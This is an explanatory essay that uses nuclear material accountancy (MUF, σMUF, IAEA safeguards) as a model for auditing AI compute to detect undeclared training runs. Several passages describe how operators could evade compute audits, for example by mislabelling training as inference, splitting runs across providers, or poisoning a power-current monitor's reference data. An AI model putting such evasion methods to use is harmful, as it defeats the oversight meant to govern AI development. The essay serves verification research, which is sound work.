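# Nuclear material accountancy as a model for auditing AI compute

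## What nuclear inspectors and compute auditors each want to show

Nuclear material accountancy is the bookkeeping used to detect whether plutonium or enriched uranium has gone missing from civilian nuclear plants. A plant's operator records what comes in, what goes out and what is left. A verifier, usually the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), checks those records against its own measurements. Several researchers have proposed auditing AI data centres in a similar way. The operator would declare what its chips had computed, and a verifier would check whether the declared work accounts for the chips' available computing time.

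Nuclear inspectors and compute auditors are both mostly trying to show that something did not happen. Inspectors want to be able to report that no bomb's worth of material left peaceful use, and auditors want to be able to report that no large computation went undeclared.

### What a state declares and what the IAEA checks

A nuclear explosive needs material whose atoms split in a fast chain reaction, which in practice means plutonium or uranium enriched in the isotope uranium-235. Natural uranium is about 0.7% uranium-235, fuel for most power reactors is 3 to 5%, and weapons designers generally want around 90%. Plutonium forms inside reactor fuel as uranium absorbs neutrons, and a reprocessing plant can separate it chemically. Enrichment and reprocessing are large industrial operations. Inspectors count the material because obtaining it is generally the hardest part of making a bomb. They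 cannot simply ask a state to own none, because the same plants also serve civilian power.

States without nuclear weapons that join the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty agree to accept safeguards, the IAEA's system of checks. Under the standard agreement, described in the booklet *IAEA Safeguards* (IAEA, 1985), the state itself measures its nuclear material, keeps records for each part of each plant, takes physical inventories, and sends the agency reports and the designs of its plants. Inspectors then review the reports, visit the plants and compare what they find with what the state reported.

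The IAEA tests the hypothesis that a state has diverted nuclear material. Its inspectors don't expect to see a diversion happen, so they look for the traces it would leave, such as missing material, a broken seal or inconsistent documents. The agency does this in every country, without suspecting any in particular. Most anomalies have ordinary causes, such as a recording slip or a measurement error, and inspectors investigate each one until they can explain it. If they can explain them all, the agency concludes with high confidence that no diversion of the kind it was looking for took place. If it cannot verify that, its Director General reports this to the Board of Governors, without having to prove that a diversion happened.

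Under the standard agreement, inspectors aim to detect, in good time, the diversion of "significant quantities" of material to weapons "or for purposes unknown". A significant quantity is roughly the amount at which nobody can rule out the making of a nuclear explosive, 8 kg for plutonium. Because the agreement covers unknown purposes, an inspector who finds 8 kg of plutonium missing does not have to work out where it went or what anyone meant to do with it. A compute auditor would want the same allowance, since an operator who hid a training run would probably hide the resulting model as well.

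A declaration can be incorrect or incomplete. It is incorrect if, for example, it lists 50 kg of plutonium in a store that holds 42 kg. It is incomplete if the state has left out a store or a whole plant, even if every figure it gives is accurate. Inspectors can check correctness by measuring the things on the list, but to check completeness they have to look for things that are not on it.

For a long time the IAEA did much less to verify that a state's declarations were complete than that they were correct. In 1985 it wrote that the standard agreement foresaw no specific procedures for verifying that a state's initial inventory was complete, and that its statute did not let it search for clandestine activity. Inspectors could only check that the plants open to them had no unexplained flows of material to other places. Then Iraq came close to building a weapon despite inspections. *Nuclear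 Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) reports that this drove policymakers to strengthen the system greatly. Under law and practice since the early 1990s, the IAEA verifies both correctness and completeness, although a few states have challenged its authority to do so. Where a state has also accepted an Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access, the agency can draw what it calls a "broader conclusion", meaning that it found no sign of diverted declared material or of undeclared material or activities. The Hiroshima Report's *IAEA Safeguards Applied to the NPT NNWS* (2024) counts 74 countries for which the agency had drawn that conclusion at the end of 2022.

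### Chips, training runs and the reasons for auditing them

AI developers do most of their computing on specialised chips, often called accelerators or GPUs. A data centre houses thousands of them, and fast links join them into a cluster that can work on a single problem. In a training run, the cluster processes a very large body of text, images or other data for weeks or months, adjusting the numbers inside a model slightly at each step. Running the finished model, for instance to answer users' questions, is called inference. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist et al., 2024) also distinguishes early experiments with designs and work to refine a model after its main training, both of which use the same chips.

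Computation can be measured in FLOP or chip-hours. A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. A chip-hour is one chip available or running for one hour, and is the industry's usual billing unit. A hypothetical cluster of 100,000 chips, each with a peak rate of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, supplies 100,000 × 24 × 90 = 216 million chip-hours over 90 days. At peak rate throughout, the chips would perform 7.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Real workloads achieve only a share of the peak, called the utilization, partly because chips spend time waiting for data. At 40% utilization, the cluster would perform 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

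Lawmakers are interested in these totals because training compute is a rough (and disputed) proxy for what a model can do. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", and its developer has extra duties such as assessing systemic risks and reporting serious incidents. A 2023 US executive order set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, but a later order revoked it in January 2025. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, found that the EU, the US and the UK all relied on developers' own figures and had no independent technical means of checking them.

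*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a study of add-on hardware for policing AI chips, gives the example of a developer who claims to use 80% of a data centre for inference and 20% for training, but is using all of it for one large training run. In the invented cluster, assuming the same utilization throughout, the declared training would be 6.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and the real run 3.1 × 10²⁶. If runs above 10²⁶ FLOP had to be reported, the false claim would hide a reportable run.

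Between states, the motive is more like that of arms control. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) imagines an agreement under which the United States and China would declare in advance any training run above a set size, and neither could carry one out undeclared and unmonitored. The two would still compete, but with less risk of surprise. Daley acknowledges that this suits only some circumstances, since a country that expected a lead in AI to bring it a lasting and decisive advantage would have little reason to give warning. More modestly, an operator might want to show that a run took place as described, or that customers are getting the model they were promised and not a cheaper one. To confirm claims like these, a verifier need only check that the declaration is correct, but showing that no forbidden run took place requires accounting for everything else the chips might have been doing.

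### Two meanings of "compute accounting"

Writers on AI governance use the term "compute accounting" for two different tasks. For Heim and colleagues, it means estimating how much computation a customer used on a particular cluster. The estimate can be theoretical (the chips' peak rate, times the hours the customer had them, times an assumed utilization) or based on measurements of how busy the chips were. Both methods estimate the size of the workload. Identifying its type is a separate task, which they call workload classification. The total is useful even without the type, because no single run can have used more computation than the total.

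Such estimates are sensitive to their inputs. Heim and colleagues estimate that a run of 10²⁶ operations would need about 60,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 90 days at 34% utilization. But if an H100 has a peak of about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, that many chips would perform nearly 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations in that time, and about 38,000 would be enough for the run.

A developer's own compute estimate also depends on the utilization it assumes. *Thomson* (2026), a technical report on a family of language models, calculates training compute for the EU AI Act with the formula C = N × L × H × U, where N is the number of chips, L the length of the run in seconds, H the peak rate of each chip and U the utilization. For the larger Thomson model, the result is about 4.6 × 10²³ FLOP over 88,000 chip-hours. The report takes the utilization for each stage from measurements on a smaller model. Assuming a uniform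 30% instead would have given less than half as much compute for the same chip-hours. The difference has no practical effect here, since even the chips' theoretical peak over those hours, 7.1 × 10²³ FLOP, is far below the EU's threshold. For a developer close to the threshold, the utilization figure could determine whether the estimate exceeds it.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) use the term differently in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, as they point out in a footnote. Their verifier estimates the total computation available or performed, then checks that the declared uses add up to enough of it to leave no room for a large undeclared run. Suppose that verified uses and idle time explain 206 million of the invented cluster's 216 million chip-hours. At 40% utilization, the other 10 million would be enough for 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the auditor would want them explained.

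This balancing is the counterpart of nuclear accountancy. Estimating is more like weighing a single drum. Inspectors need the weight to complete the accounts, but it doesn't show whether there are other drums. The Thomson figures, for example, cover the developers' own runs but don't show what any other chips in the same data centre were doing in those months. Baker and colleagues prefer to balance computation, rather than electricity, data or algorithms, because high-end AI chips have fairly few other uses and take up a lot of physical space. Electricity has many other uses, and a dataset or an algorithm fits on a small storage device.

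### Who drew the nuclear comparison, and why

The simplest version of the comparison is between nuclear material and the chips themselves. A forum post, *Tracking Compute Stocks and Flows*, suggested that regulators should know in real time who holds which numbered chip, with penalties for undeclared transfers, and asked readers for precedents. It listed fissile material first, followed by firearms, some financial instruments, cars and real estate, but did not claim that the nuclear precedent fitted best. Readers added controlled drugs and export-controlled military goods. An inspector can recount chips, as with fuel rods, but knowing who holds a chip does not show what it has been computing.

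Baker examined the nuclear case at much greater length, and asked instead whether the difficulty of verification would by itself make AI treaties infeasible. The study covers nonproliferation, the US–Soviet and US–Russian arms limits, and the test bans. In each area, the strongest widely used verification system had no known major failure, while some of the weaker systems before it missed serious violations. This record is encouraging but limited, because the strong systems faced at most a few known attempts at serious cheating. Baker concluded that the foreseeable problems of verifying AI treaties could be reduced to a level that states had already managed in the nuclear case, provided that people prepared in advance. They would need affordable ways to inspect hardware without exposing secrets, and a limited early system that states could expand later. The conclusion applies to training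 on large numbers of specialised chips with built-in verification mechanisms.

In a 2025 study, Baker and colleagues borrow the structure of safeguards more directly. They adapt the IAEA's distinction between correct and complete declarations to AI. To test correctness, a verifier checks that the declared training or inference happened as declared. Completeness involves two checks, one for undeclared uses of known clusters, where compute accounting is used, and one for undeclared clusters. They also add a check for violations within honest declarations, since an operator might openly declare the deployment of a model that lacked a required approval and hope that the verifier failed to notice. In their view, a scheme is about as strong as its weakest part, because a cheater will look for the check that is easiest to get past.

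There is also a debate about institutions alongside this technical work. In Lawfare in 2024, Akash Wasil asked whether an "IAEA for AI" was desirable at all. The idea had attracted some scholars and public figures, including OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) looks for an AI counterpart to each of 24 IAEA tools and judges its technical, institutional, political and temporal feasibility, without taking a side on whether such an agency is desirable. Krawec discusses three of the tools in detail.

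| IAEA tool | Possible AI counterpart | Krawec's rating | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Source Information System, a database of news, papers and other public material | A public database on models, companies and chip shipments | High | Researchers could build it without anyone's consent |
| Voluntary Reporting Scheme, for information beyond a state's obligations | Developers publish more, such as summaries of compute usage | Medium | It depends on the companies' willingness |
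| Physical inventory listing, an itemised list of the nuclear material at a site | A confidential list of all the hardware in a data centre | Low | It needs a central body with the power to demand it |

Krawec gives the lowest rating to a hardware listing, the tool closest to accountancy. At the IAEA, inventory listings go directly into the material balance, while the other two tools provide background for checking it. Krawec considers a hardware listing sound in principle but rates it low for now because no authority exists to which operators would have to submit the list. Even with such an authority, the list would cover only what a data centre could have computed, so the verifier would still need declarations of use to compare with it.

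As of December 2026, no compute-accounting regime of this kind is operating within or between countries. There are proposals, the self-reported figures that Ansari describes, and engineering work. In August, Perrigo (2026) wrote in *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* about a small group of engineers who were still developing the technology. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a survey posted on 1 December by a writer who disclaims expertise, judged that the technical tools were not ready to deploy. If so, a treaty to pause training signed now would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites to confirm that they stayed shut.

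## The accounting area and the balance equation

Before anyone can tell whether nuclear material is missing, they have to define the area they are accounting for, which inspectors call a material balance area. The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) defines this as an area where the operator can determine the quantity of nuclear material in every transfer in or out and, when necessary, the stock inside. According to the IAEA's *Nuclear Material Accounting Handbook* (2008), the state reports whatever crosses the area's boundary, but not movements within it. Most facilities form a single area, but large, complicated ones, such as reprocessing plants, often have several.

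Inside an area, operators measure material at key measurement points, where it is in a form they can weigh, sample or count. Some of these points are at the entrances and exits, and others are where material is stored.

The IAEA sizes each area according to how accurately it can close the balance there. It also looks for boundaries where seals and cameras can help show that nothing bypassed the measurement points. If a process step involves commercial secrets, the state can ask for a special area around that step, so that the accounts cover what enters and leaves it. AI developers are at least as protective of their code and models, and would probably want a similar arrangement.

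### Closing the balance at a plutonium plant

A balance period runs from one physical inventory to the next. At the end of it, the operator works out the book inventory, which is the opening stock plus receipts minus removals. This is what should be there. The operator then measures what is there, the physical inventory. The difference is the material unaccounted for, or MUF:

MUF = opening stock + receipts − removals − closing stock

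Take an invented plant that starts the period with 50 kg of plutonium, receives 1,000 kg and ships 985 kg. Its book inventory is 65 kg. If the operator finds 50 kg, then

MUF = 50 + 1,000 − 985 − 50 = 15 kg

A positive MUF means the operator found less material than expected from the books. If the operator had found 70 kg, MUF would have been −5 kg, an apparent gain. The 50 kg found at the end becomes the opening stock of the next period.

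"Receipts" and "removals" here also cover material that appears or disappears without crossing the boundary. A reactor makes plutonium, which its operator books as an increase. Plutonium-241 decays noticeably in storage, and the operator books that as a loss. The sender and receiver of a delivery may also measure the same batch differently. If the sender of the 1,000 kg had recorded 1,005 kg, the plant would enter the sender's figure and then a separate 5 kg adjustment, called a shipper/receiver difference. MUF would still be 15 kg, and the 5 kg disagreement would be on record.

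A MUF of fifteen kilograms of plutonium is nearly two significant quantities, but it doesn't show that anyone took the material. The IAEA handbook treats MUF as an estimate of how much might have been available for diversion. Inspectors judge whether it matters by comparing it with σMUF, the spread in MUF that measurement error alone would produce.

### Countable items and bulk material

MUF should be exactly zero in an item area, such as a store holding 240 sealed fuel assemblies, each with a serial number and a recorded plutonium content. An inspector counts them, reads the numbers and checks that nobody has opened or swapped any. The recorded contents may be slightly wrong, but the same figures appear in the book inventory and the physical inventory, so the errors cancel. If the inspector finds 239 assemblies, measurement error can't explain the missing one. The IAEA treats any non-zero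 MUF in an item area as a sign of a problem to investigate, such as an accounting mistake.

A reprocessing plant handles plutonium in bulk, first as a solution and later as a powder. To find out how much is in a tank, the operator measures the volume, takes a sample and multiplies the volume by the concentration in the sample. Both measurements have errors, which do not cancel because the operator has to measure the material again when it leaves in another form. Some plutonium also sticks to pipes and filters. Even if none has been diverted, the material unaccounted for (MUF) will therefore be zero only by coincidence. If a facility handles both fuel items and bulk material, the IAEA may put the storage and assembly of the items in one accounting area and the bulk processing in another.

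### Three ledgers for a data centre

A data centre has no obvious equivalent of plutonium. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by Sastry and colleagues, compares AI training with uranium enrichment but calls the analogy inexact, because chips carry out the process and data is the material being processed. On that comparison, chips are more like centrifuges than uranium, and a count of them is only the first of three ledgers an auditor needs. The table shows all three for the invented cluster over 90 days.

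| Ledger | Amount | Where the figure comes from | Discrepancy to expect in an honest cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 100,000 | Counting serial-numbered items | Zero |
| Chip-hours | 216 million | Chips multiplied by the hours each was present | Small, if dates and meters are accurate |
| Operations | 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP at 40% utilization | Inference from chip-hours, peak rate and utilization | Almost never exactly zero |

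The chip ledger is ordinary item accounting. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) discusses a registry to which owners would have to report possession, transfer and decommissioning, which correspond closely to stock, shipments and discards in a nuclear ledger. Existing records are less complete. The US Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls, holds licence applications and export filings. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, point out that these show cumulative shipments and not what is at a site now. They therefore give the agency a record of receipts, but not of removals or closing stock.

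Items also have to match their labels. In 2026, US prosecutors indicted three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro for allegedly conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The alleged scheme involved showing inspectors non-working replica servers, with manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers, in place of machines that had already gone to China. A count of serial numbers alone would still have balanced. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors test whether the equipment works and check the stickers for tampering.

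To measure chip-hours, Baker and colleagues suggest putting electricity meters on the units that distribute power to the servers, backed by cameras and tamper-evident packaging. They expect many methods to work, because chip-hours are a fairly coarse measure with several physical signs.

Operations are the bulk quantity, and no instrument simply reads them off. In the invented cluster, one chip-hour at 40% utilization yields 10¹⁵ × 3,600 × 0.4 = 1.44 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. In one of the methods that Baker and colleagues propose, the auditor makes this conversion in reverse:

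chip-hours accounted for = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per hour × utilization)

Suppose the operator declares a training run of 7.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the auditor confirms that figure. At 40% utilization, the run would take 50 million chip-hours. If the operator says it took 60 million, the other 10 million need an explanation. The run may have been inefficient, or the chips may have been doing something else for part of the time. The auditor would assume a fairly high utilization, because an operator who could work faster than the auditor assumed would have chip-hours to spare. How accurately anyone can estimate utilization is a separate problem.

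### The compute balance

With everything converted into chip-hours, the balance is

unaccounted compute = available chip-hours − idle or failed chip-hours − chip-hours of verified declared use

Suppose that chips in the invented cluster were idle or broken for 22 million chip-hours, and that the auditor has verified declared work worth 183 million. Then

unaccounted compute = 216 million − 22 million − 183 million = 11 million chip-hours

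This is about 5% of the cluster's capacity, or the output of roughly 5,100 chips running for the whole 90 days. At 40% utilization, it is enough for about 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is above the EU's 10²⁵ threshold.

The auditor needs to check the declared idle time as much as the declared work. If the operator had declared 22 million idle chip-hours when the chips had been idle for only 11 million, the true gap would be twice as large. The balance can also be negative, like MUF, which would suggest that the operator had declared the same work twice or that the auditor had assumed too low a utilization.

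The compute balance has no opening or closing stock, because unused chip-hours can't be stored. Setting both stocks to zero in the nuclear equation leaves only receipts minus removals. The compute balance therefore compares two estimates of a flow, what the chips could have done and what they did, and there is no remaining stock that anyone could measure to settle a disagreement.

Unused chip time is lost, but in some cases an operator could save up permission to compute. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* considers chips that stop working unless they periodically receive a new licence. If the chip measured the licence's term by counting processor cycles, an operator could secretly leave it unused and keep the allowance for later. The paper suggests requiring usage reports to reduce that risk.

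Balance periods also make long training runs harder to measure. If a run starts on day 60 and ends on day 120, half of its computation falls in one 90-day period and half in the next. Both balances may close perfectly, but neither shows the size of the whole run. To measure that total, an auditor would have to keep a cumulative count for each model as well as a balance for each cluster.

### Where to draw the boundary

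A cloud provider rents the same chips to many customers, so an auditor could draw the boundary around the data centre or around a customer. Avellar and Grunewald propose drawing it around the customer. The provider would compile its allocation logs and billing records, estimate the FLOP behind each job, add up each customer's jobs and compare the result with the chip-hours billed. It would report the totals twice a year. Because these audits are fairly intrusive, they suggest limiting them to customers above some threshold in high-risk jurisdictions. US export rules did not directly regulate cloud access as of July 2026, so the proposal is for possible future rules.

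A customer could get around such an audit by using several providers. If it rented 2.5 million chip-hours from each of five providers, with chips like those in the invented cluster, each provider would see only 3.6 × 10²⁴ of the total 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Avellar and Grunewald therefore think providers would probably need to share information, as banks do to detect fraud. The nuclear system's "catch-all" balance area, which covers many small locations in a state under one account, is a rough precedent.

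Customer accounts would not show a training run that a provider secretly carried out on its own chips, because the provider would not bill itself. The bills could match the customers' jobs exactly and still omit that run, so the auditor also needs a balance for the whole data centre that starts from the chips rather than the bills.

When one training run is spread over several sites, each site's balance can look acceptable even though the total unexplained compute is large. Ten clusters, each with the same gap as the hypothetical cluster, would have a total of 110 million unexplained chip-hours, enough for 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The IAEA may combine balance areas from different sites, and a compute auditor could do the same, at least for sites under common control. The combined balance would show the total gap but not whether the sites were working together.

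The traffic between sites could help there. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes that the verifier capture all data entering and leaving a data centre, and record the time and a hash of it (a short fingerprint that changes if the data changes). On request, the operator would have to show that its declared workloads match the recorded traffic. This is close to a key measurement point on the boundary, but it measures data, not computation. It would be most useful against training spread across several sites, because the sites have to exchange results during training. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* adds that such training is less efficient than using one cluster. It needs more chips in total, which makes it harder to hide from a registry that covers most chips.

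An auditor needs dates as well as serial numbers for chips that move during a balance period. Suppose 10,000 chips leave the hypothetical cluster after 30 days. They would have supplied 7.2 million chip-hours, enough for about 10²⁵ FLOP, and an auditor who multiplied only the closing count by 90 days would miss all of it. Time in transit matters too. Plutonium weighs practically the same after two weeks in transit as after two days, but 10,000 chips secretly plugged in for those two weeks could perform 4.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Chips could prove roughly where they are by answering signals from trusted servers, because the delay limits how far away they can be. Avellar and Grunewald note that this gives little visibility during shipping and warehousing, when the auditor would most want it.

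Training and inference on the same cluster are harder to separate, because the boundary would have to divide the machines' time. Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism*, which reproduces a technical overview by the Chinese developer DeepSeek, reports that the company uses all of its inference machines to serve users at peak hours in the day and moves some of them to research and training at night, when demand falls. The chip count stays the same and the total chip-hours balance however the machines are used, so an auditor who wants to know how much training took place has to check the label on each block of hours.

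*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) tests a way to check declared work using the electric current that feeds a chip. The monitor learns what declared work looks like, scores each later stretch of time by how unusual it is, and raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold based on a reference set of declared work. In the tests, it flagged training when the reference data contained every kind of declared workload and no training. The reference data is the weak point, because an operator could add training to it. If the threshold allows false alarms on 1% of declared work, the added training needs to make up only about 1% of the reference set to raise the threshold until the monitor starts to miss hidden training, and no alarm would reveal the change. An auditor would need to be sure of the reference data before trusting the balance.

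An operator could avoid some of this by physically separating the two activities, much as the IAEA may separate item storage from bulk processing. Inference machines in small clusters, with little bandwidth to anything else, would be poorly suited to a large training run. However, the operator could not then use them to help with training at night.

A site may also contain chips that are not on any ledger. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026) suggests that comparing the electricity a site draws from the grid with readings from meters inside it could put a tight upper limit on estimates of its hidden computing, but leaves that combination to future work.

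### Adding up receipts

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes building the accounts up from individual chips. In this design, called FlexHEG, each AI chip sits in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that can read the data and instructions going in and out. This "guarantee processor" issues signed receipts recording what data the chip processed and how. Other guarantee processors can combine the receipts into broader statements, for example that training a model took less than a certain amount of computation, without revealing the exact amount or the training method.

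A developer could use the same receipts to show that it had trained no model above some limit. It would provide receipts for every workload in its data centres, and these would have to show that none of the work contributed to such a model and that the workloads together added up to the data centres' total capacity. The guarantee processors could also confirm that chips were idle or offline. Petrie and colleagues give the similar example of an operator that runs only scientific simulations and wants to prove that its chips did no AI work in a particular month.

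The sum is described in FLOP, which is awkward if capacity means the chips' peak rate. At 40% utilization, even accurate receipts would appear to leave 60% of the capacity unexplained. It would be simpler for the receipts to record chip-hours too. Each chip-hour would then either have a receipt or not, and the top level of the accounts would work like item accounting, in which any gap needs an explanation.

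The receipts for a single model also must not count the same work twice. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, the companion study, gives the example of a chip that performs 2,000 FLOP and passes the result to another, which performs 1,000 more and sends its result back with a count of 3,000. If the first chip adds that count to its own 2,000, it gets 5,000, although the true total is 3,000. The proposed design therefore keeps each chip's count separate in the log and adds the counts together only at the end.

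A developer can sometimes show that no model exceeded a compute limit even if its accounts have a gap. Suppose the invented cluster has receipts for everything except the 11 million unexplained chip-hours, and the largest model in the receipts took 7.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Adding all the missing computation to that model, at 40% utilization, would bring it to 8.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer could still reasonably claim that no model exceeded 10²⁶ FLOP, unless the missing computation ran at more than about 70% utilization. It could not claim this for a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP, even if every model in the receipts were tiny, because the missing computation alone would exceed that limit at 40% utilization.

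This reasoning assumes that nobody has split one large run into several smaller ones. A developer could export a half-trained model, bring it back disguised as training data and start a new count. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge this as an open but probably solvable problem. The companion study suggests having auditors inspect incoming data, or delaying it. With a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP per run and a three-month delay on outside data, the study estimates that reaching 10²⁷ would require ten restarts and at least 30 months. Because the delay would also hold up honest developers with new data to train on, the study proposes letting small amounts through without an explanation, but logging them so that they could not add up to a large amount over time.

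## Unaccounted-for material and measurement error

The hypothetical plutonium plant ended its balance period with 15 kg unaccounted for. Whether that is a lot depends on σMUF, the standard deviation that measurement error alone would produce in MUF. If the errors follow a bell curve, MUF at a plant where no material has been diverted will be within one σMUF of zero in about two-thirds of balance periods, and within two in about 95%.

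### Working out σMUF

Each of the four quantities in the balance has its own measurement error. Suppose the standard deviation of that error is 1% for receipts, 0.3% for removals and 2% for each stock.

| Quantity | Amount | Relative error | Error | Error squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening stock | 50 kg | 2% | 1.0 kg | 1.0 kg² |
| Receipts | 1,000 kg | 1% | 10.0 kg | 100.0 kg² |
| Removals | 985 kg | 0.3% | 3.0 kg | 8.7 kg² |
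| Closing stock | 50 kg | 2% | 1.0 kg | 1.0 kg² |

If the errors are independent, some will partly offset others, so the total is smaller than their plain sum. Their squares add up instead:

σMUF = √(1.0 + 100.0 + 8.7 + 1.0) = √110.7 ≈ 10.5 kg

An error in receipts makes the balance as uncertain as an error of the same size in removals, even though the balance adds one and subtracts the other. Nearly all of σMUF here comes from the receipts. If the operator measured everything else perfectly, σMUF would still be 10 kg, whereas halving the error on receipts would reduce it to 6 kg.

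Treating all the measurement errors as independent is a simplification. *MUF and SigmaMUF*, a guide to Sandia National Laboratories' accountancy software, derives a general formula that doesn't assume independence between the errors in the opening and closing stocks. An operator who measures both stocks with the same instrument, without recalibrating it in between, may overstate both by the same percentage. The balance adds one stock and subtracts the other, so these errors partly cancel. The formula accounts for this by subtracting 2 × opening stock × closing stock × (shared relative error)² from the variance of MUF. In the invented plant the stocks are equal, so their errors would cancel completely if the whole 2% error were shared. That would lower σMUF only from 10.5 to 10.4 kg.

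Cancellation would matter far more between receipts and removals. If one instrument overstated both by 1%, the errors would be 10 kg and 9.85 kg, and the balance would be off by only 0.15 kg. A reprocessing plant can't rely on this, because the operator has to measure the incoming solution and the outgoing powder in different ways.

### Random and systematic error

Random error varies from one measurement to the next and is as likely to make a reading too high as too low, so it averages out over many measurements. Systematic error stays the same over a series of measurements, so it doesn't average out. For example, a badly calibrated scale might read 1% high every time.

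Suppose the 1,000 kg of receipts arrive in 100 batches of 10 kg. A random error of 1% makes each batch wrong by about 0.1 kg, but the highs and lows largely offset each other, and the error in the total is only 0.1 × √100 = 1 kg. With a systematic error of 1%, every batch is wrong by 0.1 kg in the same direction, and the total is wrong by 10 kg. For n batches of equal size,

error in the total = total × √(random error² ÷ n + systematic error²)

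With a 1% random error and a 1% systematic error, the combined error is 10.05 kg, barely more than the systematic part alone. The 1% error on the invented plant's receipts must therefore be almost entirely systematic, and measuring each batch again with the same instrument would barely reduce it. The operator would have to recalibrate the instrument against material of known content, and even then some unknown bias usually remains.

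How long an error lasts also matters. Burr, Bonner and colleagues, in *An Overview of Statistical Methods used in Nuclear Safeguards*, use a model in which

measured value = true value × (1 + systematic error + random error)

Random error differs for every item, while systematic error is the same for every item in an inspection period and changes each time the instrument is recalibrated. An error that is systematic within a year can therefore behave like a random one over a decade, provided the recalibrations are independent.

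σMUF covers errors of measurement only. The IAEA's glossary excludes mistakes such as a miscopied figure. Material that nobody has measured at all, such as powder stuck inside a machine, can also push MUF well beyond σMUF without any theft.

### Alarms and missed losses

Inspectors start from the hypothesis that nothing is missing, and reject it if MUF is too large for measurement error to be a plausible explanation. Before the test they have to choose how often they are willing to raise a false alarm. If they accept one in 5% of honest balance periods, the threshold is 1.645σMUF, which for the invented plant is

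1.645 × 10.5 = 17.3 kg

A MUF of 15 kg, nearly two significant quantities, therefore raises no alarm. Measurement error alone would produce a MUF at least that large in about 8% of periods.

That doesn't show that all the plutonium is there. The glossary describes a confidence interval of two standard deviations on either side of the measured MUF. Here that interval runs from an apparent gain of 6 kg to a loss of 36 kg, so the measurements are compatible with no loss, but also with a loss of more than four significant quantities.

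Nor is the alarm threshold the amount that the test reliably detects. If exactly 17.3 kg had gone missing, measurement error would be as likely to push MUF below the threshold as above it, so inspectors would miss the loss half the time. To catch a loss 95% of the time, it has to exceed the threshold by another 1.645σMUF. The loss that inspectors can reliably detect is therefore

3.29 × 10.5 = 34.6 kg

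Bonner, Burr and colleagues (2017), in *Comprehensive Uncertainty Quantification in Nuclear Safeguards*, give the same rule, rounded to 3.3. They also calculate that to detect the loss of one significant quantity with 95% probability and a 5% false-alarm rate, a plant needs a σMUF of no more than a significant quantity divided by 3.3, or about 2.4 kg of plutonium. The invented plant's error is more than four times that.

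The next table shows the test's probability of raising an alarm at the invented plant for losses of different sizes. At a false alarm rate of 1%, the threshold rises to 24.5 kg.

| Plutonium actually missing | Chance of an alarm (5% false alarms) | Chance of an alarm (1% false alarms) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 1% |
| 8 kg | 19% | 6% |
| 16 kg | 45% | 21% |
| 24 kg | 74% | 48% |
| 35 kg | 95% | 84% |
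| 42 kg | 99% | 95% |

The right false-alarm rate is disputed. In the 1970s, an IAEA advisory group recommended a rate of 5% and a detection probability of 90 to 95%. The current IAEA glossary gives 1% as an example, and Burr and colleagues describe thresholds of two to three standard deviations, which correspond to false-alarm rates of about 2% down to 0.1%. Lyman (2005), in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*, argued for accepting more false alarms over plutonium, just as people accepted far more sensitive airport screening after the attacks of September 2001. Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman (2014), in *Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?*, acknowledge that false alarms interrupt a plant's work and that, if there are enough of them, operators may start to ignore the alarms or switch the system off.

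Accepting more false alarms would not help much at the invented plant. To catch a loss of 8 kg with 95% probability, inspectors would have to raise an alarm whenever MUF exceeded −9.3 kg. They would then investigate some apparent gains as losses, and even if no material were missing, they would raise an alarm in about 81% of periods. Only better measurements or other kinds of evidence would distinguish a loss that small from measurement error.

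All of these probabilities assume that inspectors know σMUF exactly, but they have to estimate it. Bonner and colleagues simulated a plant that lost material in four successive months. A test on the running total of MUF caught the loss 50% of the time when the sizes of the errors were known. When the team allowed for a realistic spread of 30% in the estimated random error and 50% in the estimated systematic error, the detection probability ranged from 11% to 92%. With some of the other tests they tried, it stayed above 95%.

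A compute auditor would face the same problem with the 11 million unexplained chip-hours in the invented cluster. The auditor could not tell whether that gap was alarming or routine until somebody estimated the error in the compute balance.

### Miller's estimate for Rokkasho

Because σMUF grows with the amount of material a plant handles, while a significant quantity stays at 8 kg, large plants have the most trouble. In 1990, Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology worked out what this meant for Rokkasho, a Japanese reprocessing plant designed to process 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year. Lyman gives the calculation. The smallest loss that accountancy could be expected to detect was

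E = 3.29 × relative error of the balance × plutonium processed between inventories

Miller assumed a measurement error of 1%, the IAEA's standard figure for such plants, and one physical inventory a year. The result was 246 kg, more than 30 significant quantities.

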